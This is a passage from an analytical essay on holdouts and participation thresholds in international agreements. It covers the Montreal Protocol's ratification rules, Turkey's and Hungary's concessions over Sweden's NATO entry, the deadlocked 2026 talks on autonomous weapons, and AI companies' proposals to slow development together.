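| 7 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 42 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | no outsiders | 60 |

A threshold below ten also weakens holdouts. If one of the seven demands a payment, an outsider can join in its place. The outsider would rather join and get 3 than let the treaty fail.

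Countries that plan to stay out have no reason to oppose such a rule. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) models countries that choose the threshold before they decide whether to sign. All of them may agree to it, even when some do not intend to join, because an outsider also gains from a treaty that takes effect. In the table, an outsider gains more than a member.

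This creates a different problem, since every country would like to be one of the three outsiders. A later paper, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), tested thresholds in experiments where the players voted on the rule themselves. Its results suggest that a sense of unfairness can prevent an agreement when the rule allows free riding.

### Thresholds that are too high or too low

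A threshold of ten lets a single country block the treaty. If cutting would cost one country 15 instead of 4, it will never ratify, and the other nine get nothing. With a threshold of nine, they would get 5 each. Ten still seems the best threshold from the table, and *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2014) also finds that requiring full participation would be efficient in its model.

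Countries can also fail to ratify by accident. Suppose each legislature has an independent 10% chance of rejecting the treaty even when its government wants to join. A government will try to join only if doing so raises its country's expected payoff.

| Threshold | Governments that try to join | Chance that the treaty takes effect | Expected total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 48% | 20 |
| 8 | 9 | 77% | 40 |
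| 9 | 10 | 74% | 42 |
| 10 | 10 | 35% | 21 |

The best threshold in this example is nine. At ten, one unlucky vote can defeat the treaty. At seven, three governments stay out because the others seem likely to reach the threshold without them, so one unlucky vote among the seven that try to join can also defeat it.

The best ratification threshold depends on the circumstances, but perhaps not heavily. In *Creating a good atmosphere*, a paper on climate treaties, Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) found that the best threshold changes fairly little from case to case. They also found that having many countries may improve a treaty's prospects.

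Weikard and colleagues show that a holdout can also use its power earlier, when the parties choose the threshold. In the first table, a country might say it will accept a threshold of nine but not ten. If the others believe it, they accept 5 each because they would otherwise get nothing, and the country that insisted gets 9 as a free rider. Britain, Russia and China used the same kind of power to make the test ban's clause stricter rather than looser.

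A more basic problem is that countries might not let a treaty lapse because it is one ratification short. If six have ratified and the threshold is seven, those six would still gain 2 each by going ahead. They have good reason to sign a new treaty with a lower threshold, as the American states did when they moved from thirteen to nine. A country that expects this will not ratify just to save the original treaty. The only threshold in the example that clearly avoids this problem is five, because four countries would gain nothing by going ahead.

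Five out of ten is a disappointing result, and it is similar to what economists usually predict. In *Modesty pays*, Finus (2004) notes that the standard model of environmental treaties predicts only small groups of members and cannot explain the Montreal Protocol. He lists side payments and minimum participation clauses among the changes to the model that might help. The ozone treaty's threshold cannot explain why more than a hundred countries joined after it took effect, because none of them was needed to meet the threshold.

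### Trade restrictions on outsiders

Barrett (1998) argues that the main limit on international cooperation is the difficulty of deterring free riders, and that making members comply is a lesser problem. The Montreal Protocol tries to deter free riders through trade restrictions. *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* (Shepherd, 2014) describes how its parties agree to limit trade with non-parties in the chemicals it covers. Within three years of the treaty taking effect, the parties also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Parties that did not object to the list then had a year to ban imports of those products from non-parties. Duncan Brack explains that a non-party could escape the restrictions without signing, by submitting data to show that it met the treaty's limits.

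Such restrictions become more powerful as membership grows, because an outsider loses more of its market. Suppose that in the ten-country example they cost each outsider 0.5 for every member. A country that joins spends 4 on its own cut and gains 1 from it, for a net cost of 3. With five members, staying out costs 2.5, so nobody else joins. With seven, staying out costs 3.5, so an eighth country joins, which gives the remaining two even more reason to follow. A threshold of seven is therefore enough to get all ten countries in.

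A country with a large home market and its own chemical industry would lose less from the restrictions. Suppose staying out cost the tenth country only 0.2 per member, or 1.8 in total. It would still refuse to join, but a side payment of more than 1.2 would bring it in. Without the restrictions, the payment would have to be more than 3. The other nine gain 9 in total from the tenth country's cut, so they can afford either payment. India and China were probably closer to this case than most countries.

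It is hard to say whether the restrictions or the fund did more for the ozone treaty. The summary of Barrett (2009) in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* gives much of the credit to credible sanctions and good enforcement. The OECD lists the fund among the treaty's four main innovations and mentions the trade restrictions separately. Inside Climate News credits the combination. Brack reports that even the people who negotiated the restrictions later disagreed about their purpose. Some saw them mainly as a way to get countries to join, while others thought the aim was to stop factories from moving to countries without controls, and that getting countries to join was a side effect.

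The timing suggests that the fund did more than the trade restrictions to bring in India and China. The trade provisions had been in the treaty since 1987, but both countries stayed out until after the parties had agreed to pay. This evidence is not conclusive, because the restrictions were only beginning to take effect. The list of products to be banned was still a proposal when China joined in 1991, and China could have joined partly because it saw the ban coming. It may also be impossible to separate the two effects fully, since the restrictions reduce the payment that a reluctant country needs.

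Trade restrictions may be harder to use in other treaties. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. Banning trade in CFCs costs the countries that impose the ban fairly little, but banning a large part of their imports would cost them much more, so an outsider might doubt that they would do it.

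### A veto that no threshold can remove

The ozone clause allowed the treaty to start without India and China, but it could not prevent them from emitting large amounts of CFCs later. The parties could only change the two countries' incentives, so they offered money for joining and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

They could do this on good terms because cuts by countries with over 90% of consumption would help the ozone layer for years, whatever the others did. While the parties waited, chemical companies developed substitutes and the market for CFCs shrank, so India and China had less to gain by holding out for long. A threshold would not help the three AI developers in section one, because two of them would be worse off slowing down without the third than if all three kept racing.

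## Sweden's entry into NATO: what two late ratifiers obtained

A new country can join NATO, the military alliance of North American and European countries, only after every existing member has ratified its accession. NATO has no participation threshold like the ozone treaty's. Finland and Sweden applied in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By the end of September, 28 of the 30 members had ratified both accessions, leaving only Turkey and Hungary.

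| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | Finland and Sweden apply |
| 28 June 2022 | Turkey, Finland and Sweden sign a memorandum in Madrid |
| April 2023 | Finland joins without Sweden |
| 10 July 2023 | Turkey's president agrees to send Sweden's accession to parliament |
| 23 January 2024 | Turkey's parliament approves Sweden's accession |
| 26 January 2024 | Turkey's ratification papers reach Washington, and the United States approves a sale of F-16 fighter jets to Turkey |
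| 23 February 2024 | Sweden's prime minister visits Budapest, and Hungary orders four Swedish Gripen fighter jets |
| 26 February 2024 | Hungary's parliament approves Sweden's accession |
| 7 March 2024 | Sweden joins |

Turkey and Hungary had the same veto, and Hungary used it for longer, but Hungary appears to have gained much less than Turkey. If later sellers gain more, as in the land example, Hungary should have gained the most.

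### Turkey's consent in three stages

Turkey's stated objection was that Sweden and Finland had given asylum to Kurdish politicians it considers terrorists. Some of them belonged to the PKK, a Kurdish group that has fought the Turkish state for about forty years, according to Telex's *Sweden and Hungary pledge to fight for each other* (2024).

Turkey had to agree twice, first to invite Finland and Sweden to join NATO and then to ratify their accession. In the *Trilateral Memorandum* (2022), which it signed with the two countries, Turkey agreed to support the invitation but did not say when it would ratify. Finland and Sweden promised to prevent PKK activities and to deal with Turkish extradition requests "expeditiously and thoroughly". They also promised not to support the YPG, a Kurdish militia in Syria, and confirmed that they had no arms embargo against Turkey.

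Some of this was already under way when the ministers signed the memorandum. Sweden's tougher terrorism law took effect three days later, so Sweden must have prepared it earlier. Between the signing and July 2023, Sweden also amended its constitution, expanded its cooperation against the PKK and resumed arms exports to Turkey, according to a joint statement published by NATO (2023).

Turkey still had not ratified. At a summit in Vilnius that month, Sweden also promised yearly security talks and support for Turkey's efforts to join the European Union. NATO's secretary general agreed to appoint the alliance's first counter-terrorism coordinator. In return, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan agreed to send parliament Sweden's accession protocol and work for its ratification. Five months later, he said ratification also depended on American fighter jets.

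Sweden was like the developer who buys each plot in a final sale. It had changed its constitution and laws before Turkey ratified, and each Turkish promise covered only the next step, so Turkey could ask for more at the step after that. Sweden might have done better to make its concessions conditional on ratification, but Turkey claimed to doubt whether Sweden took terrorism seriously, and a law that Sweden would drop if Turkey refused to ratify would have done little to reassure it.

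### What Finland's early admission changed

In March 2023, Turkey announced that it would consider Finland's application separately from Sweden's. Hungary also separated the two, and Finland joined the next month. Finland had made the same promises as Sweden in the Madrid memorandum, so the memorandum alone does not explain why Turkey treated them differently.

After Finland joined NATO, the delay affected only Sweden. Suppose each month of delay harms the allies by 6 units for Finland, which has a 1,300-kilometre border with Russia, and by 4 units for Sweden. To avoid another year of delay, the allies would make concessions worth up to 120 units if both countries were waiting, but only up to 48 if Sweden alone were waiting. They might concede even less, because Sweden is easier to defend when Finland is an ally.

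Separating the two applications reduced what Turkey could ask for, but it probably also made waiting easier for Turkey. Erdoğan could say that he supported enlargement and objected to only one applicant. Allies who worried most about the Finnish border had less reason to press him, and Sweden had lost a partner with a more urgent case than its own. Sweden waited another eleven months, though it is impossible to know whether it would have joined sooner if the applications had stayed together. Finland clearly benefited, and so did the allies, who would otherwise have had neither country in the alliance during those months.

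### Fighter jets as the price of consent

Sweden's membership is hard to divide, because a country is either in the alliance or not. If a holdout wants more than the agreement itself provides, the others usually have to offer it something else. Suppose Sweden's entry is worth 10 to the other allies and nothing to Turkey. If permission to buy fighter jets is worth 6 to Turkey and means a loss of only 2 for the others, they can trade it for ratification and everyone gains. Negotiators call this *issue linkage*. It can save agreements that would otherwise fail, but it also gives each side a reason to leave other disputes unsettled so that it has something to trade.

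Turkey had asked to buy the F-16s in October 2021, seven months before Sweden applied. The Biden administration supported the sale, but some members of Congress objected because of Turkey's human rights record. In February 2023, a bipartisan group of senators added another objection, telling President Biden in a letter that Congress could not consider the sale until Turkey had ratified both accessions (U.S. Senate, 2023).

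The Biden administration officially refused to link the F-16 sale to Sweden's accession, according to *U.S. Congress says F-16 sale to Turkey depends on NATO approval*. Biden was less careful after a call with Erdoğan that May. Cyprus Mail's *Biden says he and Erdogan talked about F-16s, Sweden's NATO bid* (2023) quotes him as saying, "I told him we wanted a deal with Sweden, so let's get that done." In December, Erdoğan asked Congress and the Turkish parliament to act "simultaneously". The Independent reports that he also wanted Canada to lift its arms export restrictions and said, "All of these are linked."

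Coşkun (2024) notes that the Turkish and US governments did not trust each other, which may explain why they proceeded in small steps. Turkey's parliament voted on 23 January. The next day, Biden urged congressional leaders to approve the sale of F-16s to Turkey, and Erdoğan signed the ratification on 25 January. According to a US official cited in Dawn's *Washington approves sale of F-16 planes to Ankara*, the United States did not approve the sale until the ratification papers had arrived in Washington. The State Department notified Congress a few hours later.

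Canada also waited for Turkey to ratify. It had stopped selling drone technology to Turkey in 2020, after finding that Azerbaijan had used Canadian equipment in fighting against ethnic Armenian forces. According to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Canada to restart parts of arms exports to Türkiye after Sweden bid* (2024), the two governments agreed in early January to a deal that would take effect once Turkey ratified. On 29 January, Global Affairs Canada's *Notice to Exporters No. 1108* (2024) ended the policy of normally refusing permits for arms exports to Turkey. In return, the Turkish government now has to state whether it will pass the equipment it buys on to countries outside NATO.

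Turkey's net gain was smaller than this list suggests. Its delay had become a major obstacle to the F-16 sale, according to *US advances fighter jet sale to Turkey, Greece; Congress likely to approve* (The Star, 2024). Canada had also broken off its export talks in 2022 because Turkey objected to the two applications. Because of the veto, Turkey's allies had withheld some of the things it later received. However, the senior senators who had objected to the sale on human rights grounds also gave way. *U.S. approves sale of fighter jets to Turkey and Greece* (Lee, 2024) reports that one of them, Ben Cardin, cited Turkey's commitments to improve its record. Without the veto, Congress might have continued to block the sale for years.

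The deal was also worth less to Turkey than the $23 billion reported in headlines, which was the price Turkey would pay for 40 new jets and 79 upgrade kits. Turkey gave up the kits in November 2024 because its own industry could do the upgrades. By September 2026, it had made a first payment for the new jets, but 2030 was a realistic date for the first delivery, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD Kongre raporunda F-35 sürprizi! Türkiye için kritik teslimat formülünü yazdılar* (2026).

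The United States also had to consider Greece, an ally with a long history of tension with Turkey. It approved an $8.6 billion sale of more advanced F-35 jets to Greece on the same day. A concession to one member can therefore lead another to demand one, even if the other has already ratified.

### What Hungary received for voting last

The Hungarian government first promised to ratify by the end of 2022, then by spring 2023. According to Telex, the government explained the delay at different times by saying that parliament was busy, that Swedish politicians had insulted Hungary by criticizing its democracy, and that the governing party, Fidesz, was divided. It also pointed out that Turkey had not voted yet and insisted that Hungary would not be last.

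By early 2024, Hungary's main demand was a visit from the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson. Sweden dismissed the idea at first but later accepted it. At the meeting in Budapest on 23 February, Hungary ordered four Gripen fighter jets, and its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, said parliament would vote on Sweden's accession the following Monday.

Some newspapers presented Hungary's vote as given in return for the jets. The South China Morning Post's *Hungary to let Sweden into Nato following jet fighter deal*, for example, presents ratification as a result of Sweden's agreement to sell them. Orbán denied this and said that NATO membership was "not a business agreement". The timing suggests that the two were connected, but no public evidence comparable to the senators' letter or Erdoğan's statements about the F-16s shows an exchange.

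Hungary also had an ordinary reason to do business with Sweden. It already flew 14 Gripens under a lease that would end in 2026, when it would own the aircraft (European Security & Defence, 2024). The new order extended a contract from 2001, and Saab, which makes the Gripen, also agreed to help set up a technology centre in Hungary (Saab, 2024). Sweden may have offered good terms to secure the vote, but it was also glad to sell the aircraft. *Hungary receives final Gripen combat aircraft* (Jennings, 2026) reports that all four new aircraft had arrived by June 2026.

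| Request | Result | Who provided it | Evidence of an exchange for consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey: action against Kurdish groups | New Swedish laws, a constitutional amendment and closer cooperation | Sweden | Strong: both joint statements |
| Turkey: an end to arms restrictions | Exports resumed | Sweden and Canada | Strong for Sweden; for Canada, press reports and the timing |
| Turkey: F-16s | Permission to buy them | The United States | Strong: public statements by Erdoğan and senators |
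| Hungary: a visit by Kristersson | He came | Sweden | Fairly strong: Orbán had hinted that it was a condition |
| Hungary: an end to criticism of its democracy | No public promise | Nobody | None |
| Hungary: no public demand for jets | Four Gripens, which Hungary paid for | Sweden | Weak: mainly the timing |

### Why Turkey gained more than Hungary

The order of voting made little difference to what each country could offer. Suppose Sweden's entry was worth 100 to the allies, and they thought Hungary was 90% likely to ratify soon after Turkey did. Turkey's ratification was then worth 90 to them, and Hungary's, a month later, 100. By then, Sweden, the United States and Canada had also made concessions that would have been partly wasted if Hungary had refused. Hungary was in the same position as Carol, who got the highest price in the land example, but that example assumes that the developer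 and each owner split the gain equally. If Turkey could get a fifth of what its consent was worth and Hungary only a twentieth, Turkey would get 18 and Hungary 5.

One likely reason Turkey obtained more than Hungary is that its refusal was more believable. Turkey had a specific complaint about Sweden, and it had refused for long enough to show that it could go without the F-16s for a while. Orbán had said that he supported Sweden's membership, and his government kept promising to ratify, so it was hard to believe that Hungary would block Sweden permanently.

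Voting last also seems to have made it harder for Hungary to refuse. While Turkey was delaying, Hungary could wait without taking all the blame, as several states do under the test-ban treaty. From 23 January, Hungary was the only obstacle. It had promised not to be last, and American and NATO officials said publicly that they expected it to act quickly. It ratified within five weeks. Carol does not face this pressure, because the other owners already have their money and do not care whether she sells.

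Turkey also wanted things that its allies could provide fairly easily. It is one of the largest operators of the F-16, so modernizing its fleet would strengthen the alliance as well. Turkey was useful in other ways too, and even the senators who threatened to block the F-16 sale praised its role in the deal that let Ukraine export grain. Hungary's complaint was harder to settle through a trade, because Kristersson could visit Budapest but could not easily promise that Swedish politicians would stop criticizing the Hungarian government.

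The threat of punishment explains the difference less well. Turkey was at least as exposed as Hungary, since Congress could block the sale of F-16s and one senator had suggested sanctions, according to Defense News' *Senators want to block Turkey F-16 sale until NATO expansion succeeds* (2023). But the allies could also use the jets to reward Turkey, and the administration wanted to sell them anyway. Hungary depended on Sweden to support its entire fighter fleet, which may have discouraged it from asking for too much.

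Orbán may also have wanted the delay itself more than a concession from Sweden, because it gave him attention at home and a way to answer criticism from abroad. If so, he already had much of what he wanted by the time Kristersson arrived. Hungary could also have received something in private. But if it was trying to get as much as possible for its vote, it chose a poor strategy, because it never said clearly what it wanted.

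## The 2026 talks on autonomous weapons: one state can stop the text

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2026 its 128 parties met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating rules for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Khaama Press's summary of Reuters' reporting. The parties agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports, and left open whether it would be binding.

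### A veto over the agenda

The parties decide by consensus, so no state has to vote for a text. The chair describes a decision, asks whether the meeting agrees, and declares it adopted if no delegate objects. A state that dislikes a text may stay silent to let it pass, or because another state has already objected.

The same rule covers the agenda and the rules of procedure, so a state can prevent a decision about weapons without opposing it, by objecting to an earlier item in the programme. If the conference lasts only five days, a long argument about procedure may be enough to prevent the decision.

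Procedure was already a problem before 2026. In a paper published by the United Nations (2025), Australia and dozens of other states objected to attempts to keep observers out of the convention's meetings. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* describes an annual meeting of the parties that lasted 31 minutes, with no general debate.

### What the experts agreed by September

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Its Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, presented the results at a preparatory meeting the following week (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, unofficial machine transcript). The report describes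 what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and confirms that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies to such weapons. It also requires human judgment and control, and lists measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

The final report was weaker than the drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported passages. The final version drops references to ethics, the weapons' design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* adds that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the text and removed a requirement that a person check AI-chosen targets before a strike.

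Austria complained that a few delegations had made these demands at the last minute. The timing gave those delegations an advantage, because the other states had spent three years on the text and would have had no report if they had refused the demands. The developer in the land example is in a similar position to those other states when it reaches Carol.

Weakening a text to win one state's consent can take far more from its supporters than it saves that state. Suppose the full text is worth 10 to each of 100 supporters and would leave one military power worse off by 50. The supporters gain 1,000 in total, so they could easily compensate the military power if they had something it wanted. Otherwise, they must cut the text until it no longer harms that power. If the remaining text is worth 3 to each supporter, they have given up 700 to spare the military power a loss of 50. Compensation,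 such as money for a land seller or fighter jets for Turkey, would leave the agreement itself intact. No supporter of binding rules appears to have offered Russia or the United States anything comparable.

Later talks could still restore the deleted passages. The experts recommended that the parties endorse their text without prejudice to later discussions, and Norway and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted to settle the missing points in treaty negotiations. But the states that had removed those passages could object again.

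### The conference of 16–21 November

By September, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate. Of these, 70 were among the convention's 128 parties, which would have been a majority in a vote. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. According to RBC-Ukraine, they wanted to finish the negotiations within a year.

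On the conference's first morning, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate, which prevented the parties from adopting an agenda. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that the session stopped before noon and the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, moved the talks into closed consultations. Russian objections caused several formal meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

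On Thursday, Russia repeatedly asked for changes to the draft report. Some concerned passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. The United States wanted to give the negotiations five years, while France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding rules. The parties agreed shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday. They had not formally reviewed the convention and its existing protocols, which was the conference's regular business.

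According to Anews, the final mandate has the experts spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with "other possible measures". In 2028 they are to recommend what legal form the instrument should take. The table compares this mandate with the seven states' proposal and two earlier mandates. The 2021 wording comes from a statement by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups.

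| Text | What the parties or experts would do | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 mandate | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | 2022 |
| 2023 mandate | Formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, legal form open | 2024–2026 |
| Seven-state proposal, 2026 | Negotiate a binding instrument | One year |
| Final mandate, 2026 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus, legal form open | 2027–2028 |

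Over five years of talks, what the experts must produce has changed from possible measures to elements of an instrument, and then to an instrument. This progress is real but slow. The word "elaborate" was not an advance, because the parties had already used it in 2021.

The outcome's timing is closer to the one year that the seven states wanted than to the five years the United States wanted, but its content is closer to the American position. In September the United States had asked for more work on how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, and that is the subject of the new mandate. An instrument that only explained existing law would satisfy the mandate.

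### Who blocked a binding treaty

News reports disagree about who was responsible. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, blames Russia in its headline. It cites diplomats who said Russia obstructed the talks deliberately and in bad faith, while the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept. The News International and Mother Jones (2026) instead name the United States, Russia and Israel.

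Good evidence supports both accounts. Russia stopped the proceedings. But a month earlier, the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations, with Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea against. No state has a veto in the Assembly, so the American and Israeli votes could not have blocked the resolution and probably reflect what those governments wanted. Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a repost of a German article by heise online, says that Russia, the United States and Israel all reject binding rules in principle.

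| Country | October resolution | Position in September | Position or conduct in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | No case for new restrictions | Blocked the agenda, asked for many edits |
| United States | Against | Several more years of work on existing law | Asked for five years, sought a consensus text |
| Israel | Against | Continue the discussions | Opposed binding rules |
| China | Abstained | A mandate acceptable to everyone | Supported a new protocol or was open to one |
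| France | Not against | Could negotiate, but would accept less | Proposed a mixture of binding and non-binding rules |

The Guardian's list of countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, as retold by RBC-Ukraine, also includes South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany. Including France and Germany seems too strong. Both had signed a joint paper, published by the United Nations (2025), which appears to be the statement that Brazil described as supporting a move to negotiations within the convention. The German foreign ministry also told heise that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol, though it did not rule out another mandate that could win consensus.

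The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes one campaign group that also lists India among the key opponents of negotiations, alongside the United States, Russia and Israel. India asked in September for more time to deliberate, but it was not among the five countries that voted against the October resolution.

### How one objector spares the others

Under a consensus rule, far fewer states may object than are willing to. Suppose three states would each lose 5 if treaty negotiations began, and a state that objects in public loses 2 from criticism. If nobody else objects, each would rather object and lose 2 than lose 5. Once one of them has objected, the other two can stay silent and lose nothing. Only one state then objects, although any of the three would have done so if the others had stayed silent.

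The state that objects is likely to be the one that minds criticism least or the one that would lose most from the treaty. Russia may have been both. It was fighting a war in Ukraine, and campaigners suggested that it wanted to keep observers quiet about its alleged use of autonomous weapons there. Other opponents that expected Russia to object could appear cooperative with little risk, even by expressing support for a treaty they did not want. China's reported openness therefore may not mean that it wanted a treaty.

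This division of labour seems to go back years. Future of Life Institute's *Handful of countries including the US and Russia hamper discussions to ban* (2018) reports that Russia, Israel, Australia, South Korea and the United States said they could not support negotiating a treaty. But only Russia pressed for fewer meetings, and it got the next year's talks cut from ten days to seven. After the 2021 review conference also failed to open negotiations, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible.

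If this explanation is right, satisfying Russia would not have produced a treaty, because the United States or Israel would have had to object instead. Neither was certain to do so. Voting against a resolution alongside four other countries is easier than blocking a conference alone, and Hungary gave way within five weeks once it was the only country delaying Sweden's entry into NATO. But the United States had less reason than Hungary to fear its allies' displeasure, and it had never promised to support a treaty.

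### Blockers of a treaty, holdouts over the mandate

On binding rules, Russia, the United States and Israel look like blockers rather than holdouts. A holdout wants a better version of the agreement, so it should be possible to describe a treaty it would sign. In 2018 all three said they could not support negotiating a new treaty in this convention or anywhere else. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that in 2021 the United States said it preferred a non-binding text. In September 2026 Russia still saw no convincing argument for any additional restrictions and wanted to leave the form of human control to each state. No public statement from the 2026 talks names a concession that would have persuaded any of the three to accept a binding text.

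On the mandate, however, all three behaved more like holdouts, because they bargained and then agreed once the terms were weak enough. The United States asked for five years and settled for two. Russia had asked in September for a group that would remain a forum for discussion, but it accepted an instrument as the goal.

Russia also sought a concession on observers and named terms it would accept. The United Nations' transcript of the preparatory meeting's opening day (2026) records them: non-governmental organizations could speak only on their own subjects, in a "non-politicized manner" and without accusing any state. The meeting went ahead on those terms. But Russia said its consent applied only to that session and set no precedent. That left it free to raise the same objection in November, which it did. Turkey had likewise agreed to one step at a time.

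The closed consultations in November gave Russia much of what it had asked for, and campaigners complained that they were shut out of many of the discussions. Russia probably both valued this concession for itself and gained from the time the dispute took up. If observers had been its only concern, it would have had little reason to spend Thursday asking for edits to unrelated passages.

States that want no treaty may have agreed to a mandate because a complete failure could have pushed the majority to negotiate elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots made this argument about the previous mandate, which lasted three years, in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). It said that supporters of the long mandate hoped it would keep the issue from developing in the General Assembly. A campaign group is not a neutral judge of its opponents' motives, but the argument fits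 their behaviour. In September, Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and India warned against parallel sets of rules.

The majority can also have good reason to accept a weak mandate. Suppose a treaty that includes the main military powers is worth 10 to a supporter, and a treaty without them is worth 3 now but only 2 after two more years of development and deployment. If the supporter can still leave in 2028, it does better to stay if it thinks the military powers have more than a one-in-eight chance of agreeing by then. A small sign of progress may be enough to convince it that they do. But the same reasoning applies again when the mandate runs out, and each delay makes the treaty without the military powers worth less.

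### Negotiating somewhere else

States can avoid the first veto by using Article 8 of the convention. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that any state can propose a new protocol, and the UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agrees (at least 65 of the 128), a negotiating conference open to every state must follow. The 70 parties that wanted negotiations in September would have been enough. But if that conference also decided by consensus, Russia could block the protocol there.

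The alternative is to negotiate outside the convention. In 2006, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden proposed that the parties negotiate a binding instrument on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Their proposal is reprinted in Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument*. Two years later, supporters of a ban concluded a separate treaty. The *Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, lists 107 participating states, which do not include China, India or Israel. Campaigners had taken the same route to a landmine treaty in the 1990s. Four of the six states behind the 2006 proposal were also among the seven that made the 2026 proposal, so they have experience with this route.

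The General Assembly could also start negotiations that no state could veto. India, for example, could not stop the Assembly from adopting the nuclear test ban. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could avoid the test ban's later deadlock by letting their treaty take effect after a modest number of ratifications, as the ozone treaty did.

The case for leaving is that most of the world could have rules within a year or two. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out in Geneva that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months. The rules would bind members in their own wars and could stop them from supplying the weapons to others. Limiting supply matters if the danger comes partly from armed groups and criminals, who are more likely to buy such weapons than to develop the most advanced ones. A treaty might also put pressure on states that stay out. Members would no longer have to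 dilute the text to win the consent of states that do not intend to be bound.

Singapore gave the main reply at the September meeting, saying that a binding treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most capable of developing and using these weapons did not join. South Korea also wanted all major states in the process. A treaty without Russia, Israel and the United States would not have changed how those three countries fought in 2026.

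Members of a treaty also have reason to doubt its value if they border a state that hasn't joined. ThePrint mentions that several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of threats from Russia. They had given up a weapon that Russia kept, and they reconsidered when war seemed more likely. Autonomous weapons could create the same problem sooner, since Russia and Ukraine are already using drones with some autonomy against each other.

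The separate landmine treaty restrained its members for years that they might otherwise have spent waiting for Russia to agree, so the withdrawals from it do not show that it was a mistake. A treaty on autonomous weapons could probably do something similar for states without a neighbour like Russia. It would do more to limit the spread of the weapons than to restrain armies that already have them.

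It is less clear how many states would take part. South Africa wanted treaty negotiations but warned in September against moving them outside the convention. General Assembly votes are not a reliable guide, because supporting a resolution commits a country to very little. The Assembly's first resolution on these weapons won 164 votes in 2023, and the call for negotiations won 163 in 2026.

Repetition has also weakened the threat to leave. After the 2021 conference failed, a campaign statement in UNA-UK's *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* said an outside process was likely, and the group's head of campaigns expected work on a new treaty to begin in 2022. In 2026, the supporters were still asking the same conference for permission to negotiate. Russia and the United States could reasonably have concluded that most of them would accept another weak mandate rather than leave.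 A group of states that began drafting a treaty elsewhere would make that assumption riskier, even if it kept attending the Geneva talks.

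## AI developers' offers to slow down together

In 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted development to slow down, but they did not write an agreement that any company could sign or refuse. Most of their proposals depended on rival companies, the US government or China. The companies took only the few steps that depended on nobody else.

### From the July letter to the November proposals

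*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement from July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It contains no promise by any company. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* says the signatories wanted the ability to slow the research, not a pause. They disagreed about what should follow. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines hoped companies would start designing the tools before the government got involved. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement as companies.

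Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed three steps. The first was to let independent evaluators work inside each company, with desks, badges and much the same access as its own risk teams. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

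The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei wanted the US government to grant a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The third step was to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

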